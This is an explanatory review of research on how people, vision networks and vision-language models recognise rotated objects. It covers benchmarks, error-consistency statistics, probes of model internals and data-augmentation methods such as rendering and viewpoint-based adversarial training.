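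The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so it is not a guide to current ones. With 96 rotated pictures, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 points, so Claude 3 Opus's score is consistent with guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people who had unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why, because little documentation exists for these models. Gemini's training data may have included more rotated objects, or even these particular 3D models, which were available online.

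The wording of the question also affected the scores. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got wrong, a different wording lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Swapping the order of the two names had no effect.

### Whether the test was fair to the networks

Choosing pictures based on one network's errors could make the test harder for networks in general. Ollikka and colleagues reply that people still outperform networks on the rotated pictures EfficientNet got right. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on these, while the five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy. On the pictures EfficientNet got wrong, the networks averaged 54.2%.

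The selection therefore exaggerated the gap but didn't create it. The team also argues that the selection was hardly adversarial, because EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. If that figure holds for these objects, weighting the two sets of pictures accordingly gives

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%

which is probably a better estimate of the five networks' accuracy on random poses than 67.1%.

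Limiting the comparison to pictures EfficientNet got right doesn't fully remove the bias, because EfficientNet also supplied the wrong names for those pictures. Other networks may be more likely than people to choose these names. However, EfficientNet supplied the wrong names for the upright pictures too, and the networks almost never chose them. The wrong names alone therefore can't explain the errors, though they may increase them when an object is rotated.

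The team used synthetic objects without backgrounds to isolate the effect of rotation, but this means the scores don't predict accuracy on photographs. The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects turned by just 10 degrees, so the rendering was not the main problem.

Offering a choice of two names could favour people over vision networks. Someone who can't identify a rotated stretcher may reinterpret the picture after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick", but a vision network computes the same scores whichever two names are offered. Vision-language models receive the names with the picture, and Ollikka and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason most of them beat the vision networks.

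Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, tested the number of options and the viewing time on photographs. They showed 600 ObjectNet pictures of ten kinds of object to 25 people, who chose from ten names. People were right 86% of the time after 50 ms and 92% after 200 ms. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched people at 200 ms and did slightly better than them at 50 ms, though the evidence for that lead was weak. Most of the other models did worse than people at 200 ms, even after the team retrained the models' last layers on the ten categories.

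People's accuracy held up when they had to name the objects without a list of options, while the models' accuracy fell unless the models had been retrained for the task. But Kul and Wills had removed pictures in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or partly out of frame, and ObjectNet varies the room and camera angle as well as the object's rotation, so their result may not extend to a stretcher in a random pose.

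### Comparing errors image by image

A person and a network can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two viewers' accuracies. If their errors were independent, the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong would be

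c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency κ compares this with the agreement that actually occurs, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and a network on 70:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person and the network agree on 62 + 12 = 74 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on a fraction 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the pictures, so κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / 0.38 ≈ 0.32. A κ of 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative κ means less. κ can reach its maximum of 1 only when both viewers are equally accurate. Here, even if the person were right on every picture the network got right, they would agree on only 90 pictures and κ would be 0.74.

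Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, compared with 0.068 for people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the brain's visual system, did no better, with 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so it made much the same errors as an ordinary network. People are inconsistent, so no model could be expected to reach a κ of 1 with them, and the figure for pairs of people is needed for comparison.

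The measure also works only if both viewers make a reasonable number of errors without just guessing. Ollikka and colleagues therefore used the answers of people who saw the rotated pictures for 40 ms, since those with unlimited time made almost no errors. The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. This is weaker evidence than it seems that networks and people use different methods, because at 40 ms people must often have been guessing between the two names, and random guesses lower a person's κ with every other viewer. The team does report that people's error patterns were more unpredictable overall.

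Their other comparison is more persuasive. The five networks did 26 points worse on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got wrong than on those it got right, while people showed no significant difference, even when they saw each picture for only 40 ms. Poses that are hard for one network therefore tend to be hard for others, but not especially hard for people.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest, based on individual pictures, that networks rely more on details and people more on overall structure. For example, a stretcher resembles matchsticks in its legs but not in its overall shape. People who glimpsed a jellyfish had trouble telling it from a lampshade, while networks could use the pattern on its body. The researchers acknowledge that testing this properly would require changing the texture of 3D objects independently of their structure.

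Studies disagree on whether newer models make more human-like errors. Kul and Wills cite some that found closer agreement with people and others that found the most accurate models becoming less human-like. Averages can make such studies hard to compare. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes how the model-vs-human benchmark averages κ across people, then across strengths of each image distortion, and then across distortions. The result can mix conditions where people rarely err with others where they mostly guess.

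### What people might do with the extra time

Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations for why people need longer to recognise rotated objects, including evidence accumulation. Coarse and fine details reach the brain's visual areas at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look gives the brain more and better information. Psychologists often model this as a running total of evidence for each possible answer, and the person decides when one total reaches a threshold. An unusual pose would provide weaker evidence, so the total would take longer to reach the threshold.

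Another explanation is recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Signals seem to travel mostly forward for the first 80 ms or so, and a mask is thought to disrupt the feedback that follows. This would fit the rise in accuracy from 40 to 150 ms. Exchanges with other brain areas, including those that control eye movements, probably begin only after about 150 ms, so they could help only with the later improvement. These explanations can overlap, since the brain may use recurrent circuits to accumulate evidence.

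People may also turn the object in their minds. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings of block figures showed the same figure or mirror images. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the figures, and rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the picture plane. Pierre Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the time to name sketches of everyday objects also rose with their rotation from upright.

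In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) question whether people mentally turn the object smoothly. They let people rotate one of two block figures with a thumbstick but hid the figure while it turned. People made about one turn per question, averaging 73 degrees, and usually answered once the figures were within 45 degrees of each other. Some answers were also too fast for a steady rotation through the whole angle. Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can jump between orientations. Their network works in a similar way and reproduces people's accuracy and response times, but they trained it only on block figures.

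At 60 degrees per second, the 110 ms difference between the two short viewing times would allow a turn of less than 7 degrees. That doesn't rule out mental rotation, because observers had unlimited time to answer and could have kept turning a remembered picture after the mask appeared.

A limit on response time restricts both how long people can view a picture and how long they can process it. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025), 148 people had to name the object when a beep sounded, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The picture stayed on the screen until they answered. Accuracy rose with time even though these were ordinary ImageNet photographs, some with added noise or blur, so improvement with time isn't enough to show mental rotation. Subramanian and colleagues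 also tested four networks that can use more or less computation on a picture. The recurrent one matched people's pattern of speed and accuracy worst, so adding recurrence to a network doesn't necessarily make it behave like a person.

Using beeps with rotated objects would help distinguish the explanations. Mental rotation predicts that the time needed increases steadily with the angle from upright, by similar amounts for in-plane and out-of-plane rotations. Evidence accumulation predicts that the time depends on how much the visible surfaces reveal, so a small turn that hides a watch's face could add more time than a large one that leaves it visible. To distinguish accumulation from recurrence, an experimenter could show the same picture in several brief glimpses, each followed by a mask. Extra glimpses should help more if people mainly need more evidence than if they need uninterrupted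 feedback. Tracking or restricting eye movements would test the role of repeated glances.

Ollikka and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that they did not vary the angle systematically. Recognising an object in one pose makes it easier to recognise in another, so each person can see each everyday object only once. They suggest using artificial objects instead.

### Matching shapes without names

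The MOCHI benchmark includes such objects and doesn't require anyone to name them. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, assembled more than 2,000 sets of three pictures. Two pictures in each set show the same object from different viewpoints, and the usual task is to find the one that shows a different object. The objects range from chairs and cars to computer-generated abstract shapes, and many of the pictures have no colour or surface texture to help with matching. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials.

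Because some trials had a different number of options, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100%:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People scored 78%, which corresponds to about 85% correct when there are three options. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, or about 63% correct. The best CLIP model scored 33%, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was at chance. The models' scores came from a small classifier that the team trained on similar questions to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, an advantage people did not have.

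People took longer on the questions that were harder for DINOv2. Different people also tended to look at the same parts of an object, but DINOv2's attention did not predict where they looked. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who see the pictures for less than 100 ms do about as well as vision models on this kind of task. Bonnen and colleagues take this to mean that the models capture only the first, forward pass of human vision.

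Two years later, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, reported a model that matched people. VGGT learns from sets of pictures of the same scene from different positions, and has to predict where each camera was and how far away each pixel's surface is. It also gives a confidence c for each pixel. Leaving out a term for smoothness, the loss for a pixel with depth error e is

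L = c·e − α log c

The first term penalises high confidence when the depth is wrong, and the second penalises low confidence. For a given error e, the loss is lowest at c = α/e, so the model learns to assign high confidence where its errors are likely to be small. If two pictures show the same object, points on its surface should correspond, which should make depth easier to predict.

The team used this confidence to find the odd one out, without further training. Suppose VGGT's average confidence is 5 for pictures A and A′ together, 2 for A and B, and 3 for A′ and B. Averaging over the two pairs that include each picture gives 3.5 for A, 4 for A′ and 2.5 for B. B has the lowest average, so it is the odd one out.

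Across 21 conditions from MOCHI, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which VGGT uses as its vision encoder, scored 28.5%. Part of the gap between the two models may come from how the team obtained the answers. VGGT processes two pictures together, while DINOv2 processed each one separately and the team compared the resulting features. DINOv2-Large had scored 40% with the trained classifier in the 2024 study, but VGGT's lead is far larger than the difference between those two DINOv2 scores. Training on several views is not enough to match people, because three other models trained this way scored lower than people.

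VGGT's confidence also tended to be higher on questions that people found easier. When the team sorted the questions into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the odd picture from the other two, people's accuracy ranged from 63.0% in the lowest group to 92.5% in the highest. People also took longer on questions where VGGT settled on the correct answer in a later layer. The correlation between group averages was 0.80, but averaging removes much of the variation between questions. After controlling for confidence, the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation. The researchers acknowledge that the timing may match because the same questions are hard for both people and VGGT, and not because both use the same method.

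VGGT's result weakens the argument that models need feedback or eye movements to match people who have time to look, because VGGT uses a single forward pass, although a deep stack of layers may perform some of the same computation as a recurrent circuit. But MOCHI always provides another view of the same object, whereas someone identifying an overturned truck has to match it to a memory of trucks. VGGT predicts depth and camera positions and doesn't name objects, so its score on MOCHI doesn't show that it could help a classifier recognise the truck.

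## Testing vision-language models on rotated objects

Tests of vision-language models on rotated objects ask four different questions, which are easy to confuse. For a fire truck, they would be:

- What is this?
- Do these two pictures show the same truck?
- Which way is the truck facing, or how far has it turned?
- What would the truck look like after another quarter turn?

A model can answer some of these questions and fail others. Ollikka and colleagues asked only the naming question, and the vision-language models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored from chance to human level. More recent tests have focused on the other three questions.

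### Matching a picture to its rotated copy

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six models pairs of pictures and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. In half of the pairs, the second picture was the first one turned in its plane. In the other half, it was a turned copy of a different picture. Their benchmark, SERGE, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven subjects, such as a dog or a guitar, as well as handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The table gives the share of true rotations that each model accepted:

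| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

All six models named the subject of every photograph correctly when choosing from the seven options. Qwen3-VL-8B nevertheless rejected nearly every true rotation, while GPT-5.2 did well at both tasks. The naming questions showed the upright picture beside the rotated one, so a model could have answered from the upright picture alone. The perfect naming scores are therefore weak evidence that these models can name a rotated object.

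GPT-5.2 could have succeeded on photographs without much geometric reasoning either. The false pairs always came from different pictures, so a model could identify a true pair by its contents, such as the same dog on the same lawn. A harder test would include mirror images, as Shepard and Metzler's did with block figures, because a mirrored photograph has the same contents as the original but can't be rotated in the plane to match it.

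The low scores may also understate what the models can see. No model accepted a false pair of photographs, and the smaller models answered no to almost everything, so the models may have been biased toward answering no. Qiu and colleagues tested this by putting two labelled examples before the question. With the examples, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of true rotations of Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and rejected 91% of false pairs, down from 94%. On Braille, it accepted 73% of true rotations, up from 8%, and still rejected 92% of false pairs. These sets are small (the percentages imply 47 and 26 characters), but the gains are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 must have been able to see many of the rotations it had rejected. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

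Another kind of prompt, which showed a character at four angles, mostly increased how often models answered yes. With it, Qwen3-VL-30B answered yes for 87% of true rotations of Malayalam characters but also for 77% of false pairs, so its overall accuracy rose only from 51% to 55%.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on recognising what a picture shows and have little grasp of geometry without that help. The decline from photographs to sketches fits this explanation, but the results for characters fit it less well. If familiarity were the main factor, both kinds of English letter should have been easier than characters from scripts such as Glagolitic. Across both kinds of pair, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 76% on the 50 scripts, 74% on printed English letters and 68% on handwritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on printed English letters (89%), but did worse on handwritten ones (68%) than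 on the 50 scripts (77%).

### Judging how far an object has turned

SERGE uses only in-plane rotations. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested out-of-plane rotation with a benchmark called OR-Bench. They used photographs of products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, which gave 72 frames per product. The angle between frames i and j follows from their numbers:

θ = 5° × min(k, 72 − k), where k = |i − j|

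Frames 2 and 68, for example, are 66 steps apart in one direction and 6 in the other, so the angle between them is 30 degrees. The team left out objects that look similar from several sides, such as vases, and wrote 2,109 questions about the remaining 73. They tested twelve models on all the questions and five people on a sample of 628.

| Question | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
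|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 50% |
| By under 60°, 60° to 120°, or over 120°? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| By which of nine angles? | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% | 11.1% |
| Which picture shows a named side, such as the left? | 54.4% | 75.9% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Which of two pairs shows the larger turn? | 41.7% | 56.4% | 72.1% | 33.3% |
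| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 29.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 25% |

An eighth task asked for the angle without offering options, and the results were similar to those with nine options.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can tell whether an object has turned but not how far. The first claim is doubtful. When the object had not turned, the two pictures were the same frame, so a model could score 100% by checking whether they were identical. Two separate photographs of the unturned object, perhaps under different lighting, would have made a better test.

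Identical pictures also make the questions about angles easier. The nine angles, from 0° to 180°, occur equally often, so 27 of the 243 questions about the range of the turn show the same picture twice. A model that answered "under 60°" for those and "60° to 120°" for everything else would be right on 27 + 81 = 108 questions, or 44.4%, which is better than the average of the twelve models. On the questions with nine options, answering 0° for identical pictures and 90° for all others would score 54 out of 243, or 22.2%, which is exactly what four of the twelve models scored.

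Most of the models also do little better than guessing when they have to predict a view. When an object turns out of the image plane, a model may have to work out what a hidden side looks like. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) avoids this difficulty by asking what an image will show after a 180-degree in-plane turn. Its images can change meaning when they are upside down, as 91 becomes 16. The paper reports that models' failures on this task are not simply failures to recognise rotated images. Reading an upside-down number is therefore a separate ability from predicting what a number will become when it is turned.

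### Why the answer is so often 90 degrees

The models' answers on OR-Bench are close to those they would give by always answering 0 degrees for identical pictures and 90 for the rest. Wang and colleagues found that three open models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees from the nine options in 91.8% to 99.6% of their answers, although one of these angles is the correct answer only a third of the time. The researchers call this canonical-angle collapse. ("Canonical" here refers to round-number angles, not to an object's canonical pose.) GPT-5.4 had a milder form of the problem, choosing one of the three angles in 68.9% of its answers.

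The three open models recognised every pair with no rotation. They answered 90 degrees in 67% to 75% of cases, but only about 13% of those answers were correct, close to the 11% expected from the share of 90-degree questions. Rounding can't explain this pattern, because a model that rounded would answer 0 for a turn of 30 degrees and 180 for a turn of 150. People also made errors, but they tended to confuse neighbouring angles such as 30 and 45 degrees. Exact-match scoring counts that mistake the same as confusing 30 with 180, so the question with three ranges gives a fairer comparison between people and models.

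To test whether the preference for round numbers came from the pictures, Wang and colleagues asked the same questions without them. At least 97.5% of the answers were still 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The preference must therefore come largely from the language model, whose training text presumably mentions right angles far more often than turns of 135 degrees. Restoring the pictures changed 37% of the answers, but most of the improvement was in recognising identical pairs.

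Vision-language models can also give the same answer for most in-plane rotations. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* gave two models 180 copies of a dog photograph, rotated in one-degree steps, and asked how far each copy had been rotated. LLaVA-OneVision answered 90 degrees for 149 of them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142.

Wang and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens (pieces of text), which leaves little room for working through a problem. Giving the three open models more room and asking them to reason step by step changed their average score over the eight tasks by less than one point for two of them and lowered it by about three points for the third. GPT-5.4 might have gained more from this.

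### Where the information is lost

A model that always answers 90 degrees could have lost the orientation information in its encoder, its connector or its language model. Researchers have trained linear probes on the features of frozen networks to find out which.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* did this for the encoders of four open models. For each picture, it trained one linear function of the features x to predict the sine of the angle and another to predict the cosine, and combined them:

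θ = atan2(a · x, b · x)

Here a and b are the learned weights, and atan2 recovers an angle from its sine and cosine. The average error was below 3 degrees for every picture, and 0.36 degrees for a koala rotated against a fixed background. The paper therefore rejects the theory that the encoders fail to preserve orientation.

The result is narrow because the researchers trained and tested each probe on rotated copies of the same picture. They used 80% of the angles for training, so nearly every test angle was within a degree or two of a training angle. The probe could succeed as long as the features changed smoothly as that picture rotated. A language model needs a more general feature, such as one that indicates "upside down" even for a dog it has never seen. When the researchers rotated the background as well, estimates of the object's angle became nearly random, which suggests that the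 probes had learned cues specific to one picture.

The paper suggests that models may struggle to use the information because it is spread across so many features. For LLaVA-OneVision, the researchers had to replace at least 540,000 of about 3.4 million feature values before the probe mistook one angle for another. But their type of probe, ridge regression, penalises large weights and so tends to rely a little on many features, even when a few would be enough. Widely spread information also isn't necessarily hard to use, since a linear probe can extract it.

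Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, using objects that were absent from the probe's training set. They rescaled accuracy in the same way as the MOCHI benchmark, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. On the question with three ranges, spotting identical pictures and otherwise giving one fixed answer scores 16.7. Probes of the encoder's eighth layer scored 28.4, 35.8 and 38.9 for the three open models, which is an accuracy of 52% to 59%. The models' own answers scored between −1.9 and 12.3. So the encoders contain some information about how far a new object has turned, but the models' answers mostly don't reflect it.

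The team also probed the language model's last internal state, from which it computes the first token of its answer. These probes scored 15.4 to 31.5 on the three ranges, at least 17 points above the model's own answers on each. At least some of the information had therefore passed through the connector and the language model and was lost only in the final step. However, a probe trained for one question has an advantage over a model that must answer any question. Probes trained on a different set of photographs scored only 16.0 to 22.2. Much of the information the probes picked up may therefore have been whether the two pictures were identical.

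Little information about exact angles seems to reach the last state. Probes of that state scored between 13.0 and 15.7, while answering 0 degrees for identical pictures and 90 degrees for the rest would score 12.5. The encoder probes did slightly better, with averages of 15.0 to 20.1. These probes averaged the features over the whole picture, which discards each feature's location, so the encoder may contain more information about angles than they detected.

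Qiu and colleagues also blame the later stages, but on weaker evidence. They found that the features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder stayed relatively similar when a character was rotated in-plane. They take this to mean that the encoder retains the character's identity and the language model loses it. But the encoder might produce similar features for any black strokes on a white background, in which case a rotated character's features would be no closer to the original's than to a different character's.

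He and colleagues successfully retrained the later stages of LLaVA-1.6 while keeping its encoder frozen. Together with the probes, this is good evidence that models underuse the coarse orientation information in their encoders. For small differences in out-of-plane rotation, the encoder is probably part of the problem too. None of these studies isolates the connector. He and colleagues retrained it together with the language model, and Wang and colleagues probed the stages before the connector and after the language model.

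### Putting the rotation into words

If an encoder contains information that the model doesn't use, a program could extract that information and add it to the question. Wang and colleagues built such a program, called RotationCue.

1. Take the features of both pictures from the encoder's eighth layer and average each set over the picture, giving F_A and F_B.
2. Join five lists: F_A, F_B, F_B − F_A, |F_B − F_A| and the product of F_A and F_B, entry by entry.
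3. Pass them to a small network that predicts whether the pictures show the same object, whether it has turned and, if so, whether the turn is small, medium or large.
4. Write these predictions as text, add them to the question and let the unchanged vision-language model answer.

The team trained the small network on two other collections of objects. The table shows average scores over the eight tasks, on which people scored 81.8%:

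| Added text | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| The model's own predictions | 48.6% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| RotationCue's predictions | 58.0% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| The correct values | 65.3% | 63.6% | 59.6% |

With RotationCue, Qwen3-VL-8B did better than GPT-5.4, which scored 54.4%. Adding predictions from another question slightly lowered the scores, so the content of the added text matters as well as its format.

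The largest gain, averaging 25.4 points, was on the question with three ranges, but RotationCue practically supplies the answer there because it labels turns as small, medium or large using the same ranges. The gain shows that the small network can predict the range, which the vision-language model only has to repeat. RotationCue also improves accuracy on exact angles mostly by narrowing the options. When the predicted range was correct, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on turned objects rose from 19.4% to 40.3%, close to the 37.5% or so expected from guessing among the nonzero angles in that range.

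Tasks that the added text doesn't answer directly give better evidence that the models can use it. At choosing the picture that shows an object after a given turn, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 16.2 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 12.5, but InternVL3.5-8B improved by only 2.6. Even with the correct values, all three models scored well below people. Some of that gap exists because the three ranges are coarse, and the rest must come from other weaknesses.

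Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B's language model on similar data. Its average rose by only 4.4 points, compared with 11.2 for RotationCue, and its scores on other spatial tests fell by 4.5 to 8 points. RotationCue left those scores almost unchanged and raised the score on SpinBench, another test of rotation and perspective, by 2.2 points. That gain is much smaller than the one on OR-Bench, so RotationCue may help mainly with the kinds of question it was designed for.

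### The newest general-purpose systems

OR-Bench's strongest model, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and stronger systems have appeared since. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared GPT-6 Astra with five other systems on 55 benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 capabilities. Two of these sound relevant to rotated objects:

| System | 3D and multi-view reasoning | Visual recognition |
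|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 77.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 77.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.8 | 70.9 |
| Fable 5 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| People | 94.1 | 98.9 |

The table doesn't show that Astra is nearly as good as people at relating different views of an object, or that it is much worse at naming one. Rasheed and colleagues list their 55 benchmarks together, without saying which ones each capability combines, and some capabilities use only parts of a benchmark. The list includes MindCube-Tiny and MMSI-Bench, which test spatial reasoning across several images and so probably contribute to the first column. But questions about the layout of a room seen from several positions are quite different from questions about an overturned truck.

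The recognition column may have even less to do with pose. One of its two reference models is SEAL, which comes from the same paper as V*Bench, a visual search benchmark on the list. If V*Bench makes up much of the column, the 21.9-point gap between Astra and people could mostly reflect skill at finding small details in large pictures. The human scores come from the separate benchmarks, where people may have worked under different conditions.

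Pose estimation, another of the 34 capabilities, means locating a person's joints. Detecting objects in 3D is more relevant here because a system has to estimate each object's position, size and orientation. Astra scored 17.3 out of 100 for average precision on this task, slightly above a specialised model's 16.8. Errors in depth or size can lower the score as much as errors in orientation, so it doesn't separately measure how well Astra judges orientation.

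Astra leads by more than 12 points in multi-view reasoning, so it would likely beat GPT-5.4 on OR-Bench. Running Astra on OR-Bench's existing questions would measure the difference. Adding pairs of different photographs of unrotated objects would test whether it recognises rotation or only notices when two pictures are identical.

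## Widening the training data

If a network mislabels overturned trucks because its training photographs never included one, the most direct fix is to add pictures of overturned trucks. A team can rotate the photographs it already has, render 3D models, search for the views that cause the most errors, or collect far more photographs. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive, but a more expensive method doesn't always produce higher accuracy on real photographs.

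### Turning and flipping photographs

The simplest data augmentation costs almost nothing. During training, a program rotates, flips or crops each photograph at random and keeps its label. To rotate a picture by an angle α, the program gives each pixel (x, y), measured from the centre, the colour that the old picture has at

(x cos α + y sin α, −x sin α + y cos α)

Every colour in the new picture comes from the old one, so a photograph of a truck's side still shows only that side, whatever the value of α. Rotation adds the missing in-plane poses but leaves all other poses as rare as before. Cropping changes the object's size and position but reveals no new surface either.

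Flipping a photograph horizontally can approximate a view it didn't show. A mirrored picture of a truck's left side looks much like its right side, because trucks are nearly symmetrical apart from the lettering. According to *3D Pose Regression using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a flip reverses the sign of the azimuth and the in-plane rotation and leaves the elevation unchanged. Flips and rotations usually don't change an image's class label, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

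Adding in-plane rotations to the training data works well for handling in-plane rotation. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) tested this on networks that estimate the 3D positions of a person's joints from their positions in a flat image. Training one network with random rotations cut its average error on rotated inputs from 176.8 to 66.0 mm, with little change in accuracy on upright inputs. The inputs were joint positions, so they had no background.

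Rotating a training photograph normally turns the background along with the object. Abbas and Deny found that the Noisy Student networks, whose training included rotated images, were very robust when the whole picture turned, but less robust when only the object turned against an upright background or when it turned out of the image plane. If outlines of the objects are available, developers could cut the objects out and rotate them separately, although the network might then learn to rely on the cut edges.

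A program can also imitate small out-of-plane turns. The 2017 paper used homographies, which warp a flat picture as if the camera had moved slightly, and calculated each warp from a 3D point cloud of the object. A homography is exact only for flat surfaces and can't reveal hidden ones, so the paper used rendered images for views missing from its photographs. *3D-Aided Data Augmentation for Robust Face Understanding* (2020) instead estimated the 3D shape of each photographed face and rotated it. If the rotation is large enough, any such program has to generate the cheek that was hidden from the camera.

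### Rendering new views

With a 3D model, a team can produce the missing surfaces:

1. Collect models for each class and discard those with a doubtful shape or label.
2. Choose camera directions, distances and lighting.
3. Render each model and place it on a background.
4. Give each render the model's label and record its pose.
5. Mix the renders with ordinary photographs and continue training the network.

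For *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with Objaverse, a large collection of 3D objects, many of which are hard to identify. They filtered it by comparing features of each shape with features of category names, which left 24,495 objects from more than 1,600 categories. They then rendered each object from 100 random viewpoints above it.

Once a 3D model is labelled correctly, all its renders are too. But a correct label can still be useless if the view doesn't show what the object is. A painting seen edge-on looks like a thin line, and training on many such views would teach the network to call any thin line a painting.

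The gap between renders and photographs is a bigger problem. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* collected 1,000 realistic 3D models, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and used nine from each class for training, adding one render to every 32 photographs. Training renders from random viewpoints raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 9.0% to 33.5% on renders of the held-out objects from especially hard viewpoints. On real images, accuracy barely changed, rising from 35.9% to 36.0% on ObjectNet's photographs and by 0.2 points on CO3D's video frames, and falling by 0.2 points on OOWL500's drone pictures.

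Some of the gain on renders had little to do with new poses. Adding renders from only the usual viewpoints raised accuracy to 19.3%, perhaps because the network adapted to rendered images. The gains on photographs may have been tiny because the network learned to treat renders as a separate kind of picture, or because nine models per class were too few. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

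Diffusion models can generate new views of an object without a 3D model. A team gives the generator a photograph of a truck and a camera movement, then copies the photograph's label to the generated picture. The generator has to make up any side that the photograph doesn't show. If its training images rarely showed the underside of a truck, the generated underside may be wrong, and a classifier trained on the picture would learn the mistake. Someone should check at least a sample by eye, because filtering out bad pictures with a classifier would tend to remove the unusual views too, since those are the ones it fails to recognise.

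### Training on the hardest views

Random renders include many views that the network already recognises. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) concentrates on the ones it gets wrong. It builds on ViewFool, the search for bad viewpoints, and alternates between searching and training:

min_W Σ_i max_{p_i} { E[L(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i)] + λ H(p_i) }, with v drawn from p_i

The part in braces is ViewFool's objective for object i, so the inner maximisation finds a distribution p_i of varied viewpoints with a high loss. The outer minimisation then changes the classifier's weights W to reduce the loss on those views.

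To cover several regions of bad viewpoints at once, VIAT replaces ViewFool's single peak with a mixture of 15 bell-shaped distributions:

p(u) = Σ_k ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²), with v = a tanh(u) + b

Each component has a weight ω_k, a centre μ_k and a width σ_k. The tanh function, with constants a and b, keeps every viewpoint within the permitted range. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 viewpoints of an object from its mixture, render them from a fast kind of NeRF and record the classifier's loss on each.
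2. Move the components towards the viewpoints with the highest loss and give more weight to the components that produced them, while keeping the mixture spread out.
3. Repeat this 50 times for every object.
4. Draw new viewpoints from the mixtures, add their renders to ordinary photographs and train the classifier for one pass.
5. Update the mixture of one random object per class with ten more rounds of search, then return to step 4.

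About half the time, VIAT draws an object's viewpoints from the mixture for another object in the same class. Hard viewpoints were similar for different sofas, for example, and sharing them helps keep the training views varied.

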